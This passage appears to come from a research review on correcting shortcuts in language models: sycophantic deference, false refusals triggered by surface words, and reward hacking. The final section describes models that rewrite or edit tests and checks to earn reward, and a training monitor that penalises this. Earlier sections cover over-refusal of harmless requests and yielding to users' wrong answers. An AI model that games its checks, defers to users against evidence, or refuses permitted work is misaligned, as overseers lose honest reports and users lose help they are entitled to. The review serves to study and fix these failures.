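This is positive when a is below c / (c + k). An objection is therefore more likely to lower accuracy if the model is already right most of the time, and more likely to raise it if the model corrects many of its mistakes.

The change in accuracy depended on the length of the reply. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens before its final choice, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and repaired 12.3% of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and repaired 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points from 66.0%. Someone who counted only the abandoned right answers would conclude that longer replies had made the model worse.

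Lee also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. In Qwen3-4B, answering without any written reasoning, the strongest setting cut the share of abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut repairs of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy stayed the same. Steering based on which first answers were actually right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, while the best version based on estimates raised it by 0.4.

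### Users and credible sources

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests whether models defer to users in particular or to any claim in the prompt. The study gave questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option to the questions the models had answered correctly. Another model chose the wrong option that looked most plausible. The sentence attributed this answer to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

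The models followed the same false claim far more often when it came from a credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor. The user still had some special influence, since a bare opinion moved the models more when it was the user's than when it was an acquaintance's.

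In a further comparison, half of the questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, and the user or source endorsed the right answer to these. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also distinguished less between an opinion and a textbook, with a gap of 6 points between source and user compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

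Opus 5 may simply hold its first answers more firmly against any contradicting claim. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model before and after a mitigation. The mitigations were two system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and, for two open models, activation steering. The prompts mentioned only the user, but adoption of claims from credible sources fell along with deference to the user. The two decreases correlated at 0.87 across the commercial models and 0.90 across the open ones. Even with a high correlation, the decreases can differ in size, so a mitigation could still remove more deference than useful updating.

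### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether the two behaviours share parts of the network, the same researchers deleted weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which the model had given in to an unsupported opinion or doubt. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if w were zero, using the approximation

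change in loss ≈ −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

They protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, about one in ten million. None of the examples used to choose the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

The table shows results before and after the deletion. "Gave in" is the share of held-out questions on which the model yielded to the user. The shifts measure how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported.

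| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in to the user (%) | 57.4 → 37.5 | 51.3 → 29.4 |
| Shift toward the user's wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Shift toward a reliable source's right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 57.0 → 57.7 | 67.9 → 64.3 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 62.4 → 61.6 | 39.6 → 40.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) score (%) | 64.0 → 64.6 | 40.9 → 37.2 |

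The deletion removed 35% of the harmful shift and 53% of the useful one in Llama, compared with 42% and 25% in Qwen. The same procedure was therefore somewhat selective for the harmful shift in Qwen but removed a larger share of the useful shift in Llama.

Llama's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Such benchmarks seldom require a model to revise an answer in light of a new claim. Deleting random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect on deference, so the result depends on which weights are deleted.

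The mitigations that don't change the weights did more harm on these benchmarks. A system prompt that began "Try to avoid being overly agreeable" lowered Llama's accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9% on MMLU and from 62.4% to 37.2% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Steering lowered its TriviaQA score to 21.6%. These questions contain no user opinion, so the mitigations must have changed how the model answers ordinary questions. Some of the loss may come from changes in answer format, which the researchers did not examine.

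They also repeated the selection using examples in which only reliable sources made claims. Of the 1,000 weights chosen this way, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 85% and 70%, while weights chosen for factual recall overlapped by about 1%. Deference and useful updating thus share a substantial portion of their weights, but not all, which leaves some room for a selective correction.

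### Training against pressure

Ma and colleagues tested ways to correct deference through training, using four open models and four datasets: EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims), PopQA (questions about mostly obscure people, places and works), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra problems with five options). After its first answer, the model received pressure (a wrong suggestion followed by "Are you sure?"), a note containing real evidence, or the same evidence presented as the user's opinion, beginning with "I think".

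Training used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred reply in each pair. In one version, every pair trained the model to keep a right answer under pressure. A joint version added pairs that trained it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

| Dataset and training | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's "I think" | Accuracy of first answer |
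|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER, pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| EX-FEVER, joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +2.6 |
| PopQA, pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | +7.8 |
| PopQA, joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| TruthfulQA, pressure only | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| TruthfulQA, joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 | 0.0 |
| AQuA, pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | −5.7 |
| AQuA, joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

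Training the model to resist pressure made it much worse at using evidence on EX-FEVER but better on PopQA. The form of the questions may explain part of the difference. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so a model that switched whenever anyone replied would score 100% on both yielding and updating without reading the evidence. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B came fairly close, with 91% yielding and 80% updating. Some of the updating it lost may therefore have been blind switching. On PopQA, a blind switch rarely produces the right name, so the gain is more likely to reflect actual use of the notes.

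Blind switching explains less on AQuA, where a model that drops a wrong answer has four others to choose from. The model's rate of updating fell 18 points when the worked solution appeared as a reference note and 53 points when the user presented it as an opinion. The model had apparently learned to discount whatever the user said, including evidence.

By a rough count on EX-FEVER, such training raises accuracy only if users apply bare pressure more often than they offer evidence. About 63% of the model's first answers were right. Per 100 questions met with bare pressure, the training saves about 21 right answers (0.63 × 33), and per 100 met with a note, it loses about 20 corrections (0.37 × 54). The training also lowers first-answer accuracy by 7 points, so pressure would have to be more common still for accuracy to rise overall.

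Across all four models, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse, though one of these drops was only 1.2 points. The accuracy of first answers rose in eight of the 16 combinations and fell in the other eight. The changes ranged from −8.5 to +7.8 points and averaged close to zero. Yielding increased only in Qwen3-8B, on all four datasets. Before training, this model had yielded least, at 17% on average.

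Joint training can avoid the loss in some cases. On EX-FEVER, it kept most of the reduction in yielding and removed the damage to updating. But in seven of the 16 combinations, it still made at least one of the three measures worse while improving another. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies produced a similar pattern.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence share machinery. Between 38% and 90% of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. The average changes in activation caused by pressure and by evidence pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical directions. But they measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so part of the similarity may come from receiving any reply at all. Lee found a similarity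 of 0.785 between comparable directions, then withdrew the result because randomly shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9. The weight-deletion experiment is stronger evidence of sharing because it involved changing one behaviour and observing the other.

If the directions overlap, subtracting the shared part should make steering more selective. Ma and colleagues removed from each direction its projection onto the other. Of 36 settings, 10 then improved both measures of updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points, and updating rose by 4.5 points with reference notes and 1.5 points with user opinions. The test had only 120 questions, so the 1.5 points amount to a single answer, and picking the best of many settings exaggerates the benefit. For Gemma-3-4B, the best setting did not remove the shared part.

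### Accuracy gains and the tests behind them

Some methods reportedly produce large gains in accuracy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one, SMART, which trains a model to reason before it gives in to the user. A search procedure generates many lines of reasoning and scores each step by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the useful steps more likely.

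| Percentage of questions | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without a challenge, untreated | 55.6 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| Right after a challenge, untreated | 12.4 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
| Right after a challenge, SMART | 51.6 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| Accepts a right suggestion, SMART | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.6 |
| Accepts a right suggestion, fine-tuned to disagree | 35.2 | 27.4 | 46.7 |

The first three rows could not have shown that a model had stopped updating its answers when challenged. A model that ignored every challenge would score about as well as the untreated model does when unchallenged, and SMART scores roughly the same.

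The last two rows come from a better test. On 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly, the user suggested the right answer and added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of disagreement rejected most of these suggestions, while SMART's models accepted most. This is good evidence that SMART did not simply train its models to reject suggestions. But the user gave no evidence for the answers, so the test measures whether a model recognises a right answer when it is suggested, not whether it can learn from a document. Beigi and colleagues also give no figure for the untreated models, which followed wrong suggestions very often and so may well have accepted more of the right ones too.

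On tasks without a misleading user, SMART lowered accuracy on coding, general knowledge and arithmetic by 0.6 to 2.9 points in the two models tested.

Asking a model to reason step by step is a simpler correction. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made five of six models less likely to give up a right answer for the user's wrong one. The rate fell from 38% to 8% for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 8% to 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, the same kind of prompt made LLaMA2 and Mistral yield more. The suggestions in Feng and colleagues' factual questions were always wrong, so their experiment could not detect whether models became less willing to accept correct ones either. Lee's results are more reassuring because longer replies greatly increased the number of repaired answers.

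Few benchmarks test both behaviours on the same questions. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* that SycophancyEval, the benchmark used for SMART's main results, includes right and wrong user opinions but no separate evidence. Their benchmark adds an opinion, a passage of context, or both to each question. When it adds both, the model's original answer, the user's answer and the passage's answer all differ, so the reply shows which one the model followed.

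The method first has the model quote the parts of the prompt that express pressure and the parts that supply relevant information. During the answer, it reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases the model's attention to the information. If an opinion receives 30% of the attention and the method cuts its weight to a tenth while leaving the other weights unchanged, its share falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%.

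When the prompt contained both a passage and the user's opinion, the correction reduced the share of answers that followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5% in Qwen3.5-9B and raised the share that followed the passage from 44.0% to 58.2%. It therefore improved both behaviours, but the passages were deliberately false, so following them shows responsiveness to context rather than greater accuracy. The two kinds of text were also fairly easy to separate, because the passage always came before the question and the opinion after it. Separating them would be harder if a user mixed reasons and opinions in one sentence.

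Training can also reward the two behaviours separately. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses separate reward terms for pressure independence (assertions of authority leave the answer unchanged) and evidence responsiveness (different evidence changes the answer). *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that rewarding only resistance and updating does not teach a model to judge reliability. A model could satisfy both aims by changing its answer whenever a message looks like a reference note, which would be a new shortcut. The paper therefore adds examples where the model must reject a source that the prompt describes as unreliable.

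### Seeking approval or over-weighting context

Researchers disagree about why models defer to users, and the reason affects how much capability we should expect to lose by correcting it. One explanation is that deference comes from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes replies with a high predicted reward more likely. If people tend to prefer agreement, the reward model can learn that preference along with more useful ones.

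Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the consequences. In an idealised version of this training,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its replies, agreement always earns one point more than correcting the user, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, which raises the rate to 40%. Subtracting one point from the reward for agreeing with a false claim would bring it back to 20%.

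On roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a user's mistake, public reward models gave a higher average reward to replies that agreed with the mistake than to replies that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

On this account, deference is largely an addition strengthened by training on human ratings, so removing the bias in the reward need not affect how the model uses evidence. The proposed penalty is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents RLHF from increasing deference. But it applies only when the user is wrong, and developers rarely have a reliable list of such cases. Penalizing agreement with users who are right would teach the model to resist good corrections. The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy the model had before RLHF.

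Shapira, Cheng and Orgad instead attribute deference to a general process by which models revise answers in response to new text. Models rely too much on the user's opinion, but they use the same process to take in textbooks and tool results. If so, weakening the whole process should also reduce useful updating, as the system prompts and deleting weights did. A correction that preserves useful updating would have to teach the model to rely on some claims more than others.

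One experiment tested the role of approval by telling models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against models agreeing strategically to please someone who is watching. It is weaker evidence against a habit formed by human ratings, because such a habit could persist when nobody is watching. Both prompts also said that only correctness would affect the score.

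The two explanations are compatible. Models may learn to use context in ordinary training, and human ratings may then increase the weight models give to the part that comes from the user. If so, how much a correction reduces capability would depend on whether it reverses that increase or weakens the use of context in general. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia did not train a model with their penalty, so they could not measure how much useful updating a model would retain.

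## Correcting refusals triggered by surface wording

A *false refusal* occurs when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked a model how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The prompt also contained a few examples of declined harmful requests. When the examples used only a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that request", the model declined. When they gave the stock sentence and then reasons, it declined again and advised handling processes responsibly. When they gave only the reasons, it explained how to use the kill command.

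Safety training creates this heuristic. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with ordinary instructions and helpful answers. In one of Kim and Kim's experiments, about 51 of 256 harmful training requests contained the word "kill", and the set also included 1,024 ordinary instructions. If two of the ordinary instructions had contained the word, refusing every request with "kill" would have been correct for 51 of 53 training examples, or 96%. But the word is a poor guide to whether a programmer's request is harmful, because what it indicates depends on the rest of the sentence, as with negation in natural language inference.

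The association can also spread to requests that share no risky word. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give an approximate rule for how training a model to refuse request x affects another request x′:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much a change to the weights that alters the model's output on input x also alters its output on input x′. In experiments, K was high between harmful requests and harmless requests that resembled them. It stayed high throughout ordinary safety training, so the model's refusal rates for both kinds of request rose together. For a while, the model had about a 10% chance of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

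False refusals are much rarer in everyday use than on tests made of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.1–4.3% for five open-weight models on 100,000 real user prompts, some of which may have warranted refusal.

### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined which harmless parts of a harmful request become tied to refusal. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and write a harmless request that kept them. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office cabinet became one about legally retrieving documents from the cabinet. If GPT-4o would not answer the new request, they repeated the extraction. They call the harmless content that remains *refusal triggers*.

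They then rewrote the triggers at three increasing distances from the originals and tested a Llama 3 model before and after safety training. The original model had little tendency to refuse anything. The training minimised

α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on ordinary requests)

so α = 1 means training on refusals alone.

| Harmless request: share refused (%) | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
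|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Same events in other words | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One element dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The α = 1 column is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only to refuse may refuse almost anything. At α = 0.2, paraphrasing made almost no difference to refusals, while dropping several events or objects lowered them by 26 points. The model had therefore learned to refuse certain subjects and actions as well as particular words. It refused even the most distant rewrites almost half the time.

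The proposed correction trains the model on the triggers, paired with helpful answers. When 248 such examples replaced about 22,000 general instructions, the Llama 3 model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on school maths problems and from 99% to 5% on database questions. On difficult OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, it fell from nearly 100% to 59%.

Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but their results seldom show this. Across four combinations of model and training method, each tested on five harmless test sets, the corrected model refused more than the original in 16 of 20 comparisons and less in only two. Their comparison with general instructions also looks too favourable to their method. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a Llama 3 model given ordinary safety training with a similar number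 of general instructions answered 59% of OR-Bench lookalikes, compared with 41% for Xue and colleagues' corrected model. The models and training settings differ, but Xue and colleagues' baseline, a safety-trained model that refuses nearly all school maths, is unusually weak.

Harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful training requests prevented many false refusals but also let a larger share of harmful requests through. When the researchers trained on the most distant rewrites instead of the triggers, refusals of ordinary conversational requests rose from 21% to 60%, while the share of harmful requests that got past the model fell from 8.0% to 4.2%.

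### Reasons without the stock sentence

Kim and Kim changed the replies in the training data but kept the requests the same. The original replies were refusals that opened with a stock sentence and then explained the risk. Kim and Kim used a language model to move, delete or rewrite parts of these refusals. They trained base models, which had no earlier safety training, on each version. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Lookalikes are harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon.

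| Training replies to harmful requests | Harmful requests refused (%) | Lookalikes answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 98 | 40 |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 97 | 56 |
| Stock sentence alone | 97.5 | 46 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 98 | 55 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 97 | 45 |
| Reasons alone | 96 | 65 |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 95.5 | 75 |

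The polite opening did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, although it doesn't refuse anything. This is probably because the model can easily learn to begin its reply to any risky-looking request with a fixed opening, and the rest of the reply then follows the pattern learned in training. Reasons vary with the request, so to predict them the model must pay more attention to what the user is asking. Cutting the reasons to one sentence slightly raised the share of lookalikes answered, to 69%, so length doesn't explain the difference.

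To see which words affected the reply, Kim and Kim blanked out one word of the request at a time and measured the change in the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply. They sorted the results by hand for 79 questions from XSTest and 74 from OKTest, two sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The model trained on reasons alone relied on content-related words in 98.7% and 97.3% of cases. The model trained with the stock sentence included did so in only 8.8% and 13.5%, and in most of its other cases the influential word was the risky one.

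In another test, they added the stock sentence only to training replies whose requests contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. This supports the idea that the sentence ties refusal to particular words, but the effect sometimes spread to other topics. The share of harmless questions about money that it answered fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when the word was "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot".

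The scoring may exaggerate the benefit. For lookalikes, the automatic judge counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any apology or disclaimer, even if a full answer followed. A model trained to open with an apology would lose more points under this rule than one trained on reasons, so some of the 25-point gap may reflect tone. People who checked the replies of the model trained on reasons agreed closely with the judge, but their instructions were similarly strict.

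More safety data strengthened the heuristic when the replies contained only the stock sentence. As the number of harmful examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of lookalikes that Llama answered fell from 46% to 18%. When the replies contained only reasons, Llama's rate stayed at about 65%, but the rates of the other three models trained this way fell by 9 to 15 percentage points.

### Separating lookalikes before safety training

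Lu and colleagues add a contrastive learning stage before ordinary safety training. Using 250 lookalikes and 500 harmful requests, they train the model's middle layers to produce similar activations within each group and different activations between the groups. If this lowers K between the groups, later training on refusals should affect lookalikes less.

Simply adding the same 250 lookalikes, with helpful answers, to the safety-training data had little effect. On four sets of lookalikes not used in training, the average answer rate stayed the same for two models and rose from 72% to 78% for the third. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding that counterexamples need to be close to the harmful training requests, though 250 examples among 21,000 may also have been too few.

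The next table compares each correction with its own study's standard safety training. Xue and colleagues' standard training uses general instructions, and Kim and Kim's uses the stock sentence followed by reasons. The figures are averages over each study's tests, excluding XSTest for the contrastive method because it was trained on that test. Figures can be compared only within a row because the studies use different tests and scoring rules. For instance, Lu and colleagues count any safe reply to a harmful request, not just refusals.

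| Correction and model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | General benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers, Llama 3 | 100 → 96 | 10 → 71 | not measured |
| Triggers, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 → 97 | 33 → 72 | not measured |
| Triggers, Llama 2 | 93 → 88 | 43 → 78 | not measured |
| Triggers, Llama 3 with reinforcement learning | 97 → 87 | 65 → 84 | not measured |
| Reasons alone, Llama-3.1-8B | 98 → 96 | 40 → 65 | 54.1 → 53.3 |
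| Reasons alone, Mistral-7B | 99.5 → 95 | 52 → 76 | 47.1 → 47.7 |
| Reasons alone, Gemma-2-9B | 98 → 98.5 | 48 → 68 | 56.7 → 56.5 |
| Reasons alone, Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 97 | 47 → 71 | 60.0 → 58.7 |
| Contrastive stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 → 81 | 78 → 88 | 60.2 → 58.8 |
| Contrastive stage, Qwen2.5-7B | 95 → 94 | 72 → 88 | 65.2 → 67.0 |
| Contrastive stage, Llama-3-8B | 93 → 91 | 82 → 92 | 64.8 → 61.2 |

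Xue and colleagues' maths and database figures count refusals, not correct answers, so their experiments leave the effect on general ability open.

Gemma lost little or no safety or general performance when training on reasons removed the heuristic. The other models complied with harmful requests slightly more often, but this increase may be partly noise, because it mostly disappeared when GPT-5.1 judged the same replies. On four tests with adversarially worded requests, training on reasons was about as safe as standard training. The loss of safety on one set of malicious requests was as large as 9 points with 512 safety examples, but at most one point with 2,048.

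Correction clearly made the models less safe in Xue and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, where refusals of harmful requests fell by 10 points. An older activation-steering method also weakened safety in Lu and colleagues' smallest model. Steering and the contrastive stage both raised the share of harmless lookalikes answered to 88%, but safe replies to harmful requests fell from 72% to 65% with steering and rose to 81% with the contrastive stage. The difference suggests that lowering a model's tendency to refuse reduces safety when the model cannot tell harmful requests from lookalikes, but does not necessarily do so when training improves that ability.

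General benchmark scores rose in some cases and fell in others. Llama-3-8B lost 3.6 points after the contrastive stage, which Lu and colleagues attribute to their method doing little to protect stored knowledge. Training on reasons lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on school maths from 76.1% to 69.2% but raised Gemma's from 58.5% to 65.0%, so these results do not point to a general loss of reasoning ability.

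### When a crude trigger is worth keeping

A crude trigger is easy to build and errs towards caution. Ease is a weak justification when the trigger comes from training data, because about nine in ten replies in the safety dataset that Kim and Kim used already contained reasons, and a developer could remove the stock sentences automatically. It is a stronger justification for the separate classifiers that screen requests to some commercial models, since developers have to find out where a narrower boundary is safe.

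For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in one general index, mostly science questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the arrangement by arguing that the realistic alternative to losing the stronger model on about 5% of requests was having only the older model, rather than losing the stronger one on just 1%. This is a good reason to release a system with a crude trigger, but not to keep the trigger once a better one exists. Two months after launch, Anthropic announced a narrower trigger in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic still chose a wider margin on cybersecurity because the model was more capable in that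 area, and accepted that this would block some harmless uses.

The value of caution depends on how many risky-looking requests are harmful and how much damage an answer would do. Suppose a fraction h are harmful, and answering one does as much damage as w false refusals. Averaged over Kim and Kim's four models, training on reasons answered 23 more of every 100 lookalikes and let through 1.75 more of every 100 harmful requests. The correction then pays if

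(1 − h) × 23 > h × w × 1.75

If one such request in 100 is harmful, w has to be below about 1,300. It is probably lower than that for help with petty theft, but could be far higher for useful help with a biological weapon. The same correction may therefore be right for some subjects and wrong for others.

A model that refuses more often is not always more cautious. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models protein-design requests that differed only in the biological risk of the target. It measured discrimination as the refusal rate for the riskiest targets minus the rate for harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all the requests, so its discrimination was at most about 0.16. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although six models refused more often than it did. Kimi and Grok both refused all 15 clearly harmful requests in a separate set, so Kimi's extra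 refusals brought no measurable gain there, though 15 prompts are too few to reveal rare failures. The riskiest targets also appear in legitimate research, so refusing requests about them is not always correct.

To choose between a crude trigger and a narrower one, a developer would need to test both on the same real traffic and on harmful requests written by experts, including adversarial ones. The developer should count the dangerous requests that only the crude trigger stops, and check whether answering them would have given users anything they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The developer should also count the harmless requests that only the crude trigger blocks, and find out what happens to the users who sent them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted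 to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

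## Correcting shortcuts that exploit the reward

The cues in the previous sections were all in the model's input. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model shortcuts that exploit the scoring of its work. Training needs a score that a program or another model can calculate, called the *proxy reward*, while success at the intended task is the *true reward*. For a coding model, the proxy is usually whether its program passes a set of tests. If the model can also pass by altering the tests or copying an existing solution, training reinforces this as strongly as solving the task. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training or test signal without doing the intended task.

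Closing a loophole can lower a model's test score even when the model solves as many tasks as before, or more. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80 of 100 tasks, 45 by solving them and 35 by hacking. The developer then blocks the hack, so the model has to attempt the other 35 honestly. If it fails them all, its score falls from 80 to 45, though it still solves 45 tasks. If it solves 15 of them, its score falls to 60, though it now solves 60 tasks instead of 45.

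Alibaba's Qwen team found this pattern in a real coding model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the record of each attempt during training, including commands, opened files and network access, and lowers the reward if the model took a known shortcut. After each stage of training, a reviewing model looks for new shortcuts to add to the list. The table compares training without and with the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Flagged passes are those in which the monitor detected a shortcut, and all passes include both clean and flagged ones.

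| Share of tasks (%) | All passes | Clean passes | Flagged passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 → 65.7 | 36.5 → 65.0 | 41.4 → 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 → 67.2 | 50.7 → 66.3 | 23.8 → 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 → 50.4 | 33.4 → 50.3 | 20.6 → 0.1 |
| Average | 68.8 → 61.1 | 40.2 → 60.5 | 28.6 → 0.6 |

The ordinary pass rate fell by almost 8 points on average, but clean passes rose by 20. The true gain is probably smaller, because the same monitor was used to set the penalties and to identify clean passes, so any shortcut it missed counts as real success. The uncorrected model might also have been able to solve some of the flagged tasks without a shortcut.

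### A puzzle with an exact true reward

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by using a task whose true reward is easy to calculate. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the problem or the check. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle.

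With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight open models learned the hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then repeated the training with those six, but first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. This time, Qwen2.5-7B learned to hack on 96% of the puzzles, and its true reward fell as it hacked more often.

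Khalifa and colleagues compared several corrections on this model. All of them kept hacking below 20%, but their effects on honest solving differed greatly.

| Correction | Puzzles really solved | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hacked solutions from the fine-tuning data | Rose to about 78%, the highest result | An exact check of each solution, once, before training |
| Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack | Recovered and kept rising | A detector for tampering throughout training |
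| Mild instruction not to alter the check | Levelled off near 40% | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Strict instruction not to alter the check | Fell to zero | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered | Knowledge of the loophole |

Inoculation prompting involves telling the model about the loophole during training and leaving this out afterwards, so that the model learns to hack only when invited to. The model did learn this, hacking almost every puzzle in training and hardly any without the invitation. But it therefore got little practice at solving the puzzles, which probably explains the loss of capability.

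The failure of the instructions is harder to explain, and Khalifa and colleagues don't offer a reason. The model trained on filtered data learned to solve the puzzles under the same reward, so the puzzles were not too hard. Perhaps the warnings disrupted the answer format the model had learned in fine-tuning, so few answers of any kind earned a reward.

The penalties worked because the training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem, eight in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two answers solve the puzzle and six hack it, all eight score 1 without a penalty, and the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of 0.5 for each hack, the average is 0.625, so training reinforces the two solutions and discourages the hacks.

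If six answers hack and the other two fail, however, the hacks still score above average, and training reinforces them. Raising the penalty to 0.75 makes no difference here, because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores, and both shrink in the same proportion. A partial penalty can therefore discourage hacking only if the model sometimes finds a real solution. A penalty of 1 gives a hack the same score as a failure, which is the same as training on the true reward.

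Every hack in this testbed changes a file, so a simple file comparison detects all of them. Most developers have no such detector. They may find it easier to check a fixed set of training examples once, as the filtering method requires, than to judge every answer during reinforcement learning.

### How a hack stops a model from learning

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. If a hack nearly always works, training does little to encourage other approaches, and the model's few attempts to solve the task score worse than the hack whenever they fail. The model may then never produce enough real solutions to learn from. Blocking the hack early can therefore improve the model's ability as well as the accuracy of its score.

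Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this with two small open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests, but the model could rewrite the tests. For about ten training steps, both models often tried to do so but did it badly. They then spent about 15 steps mostly attempting the problems. The problems were too hard to yield much reward, so the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully.

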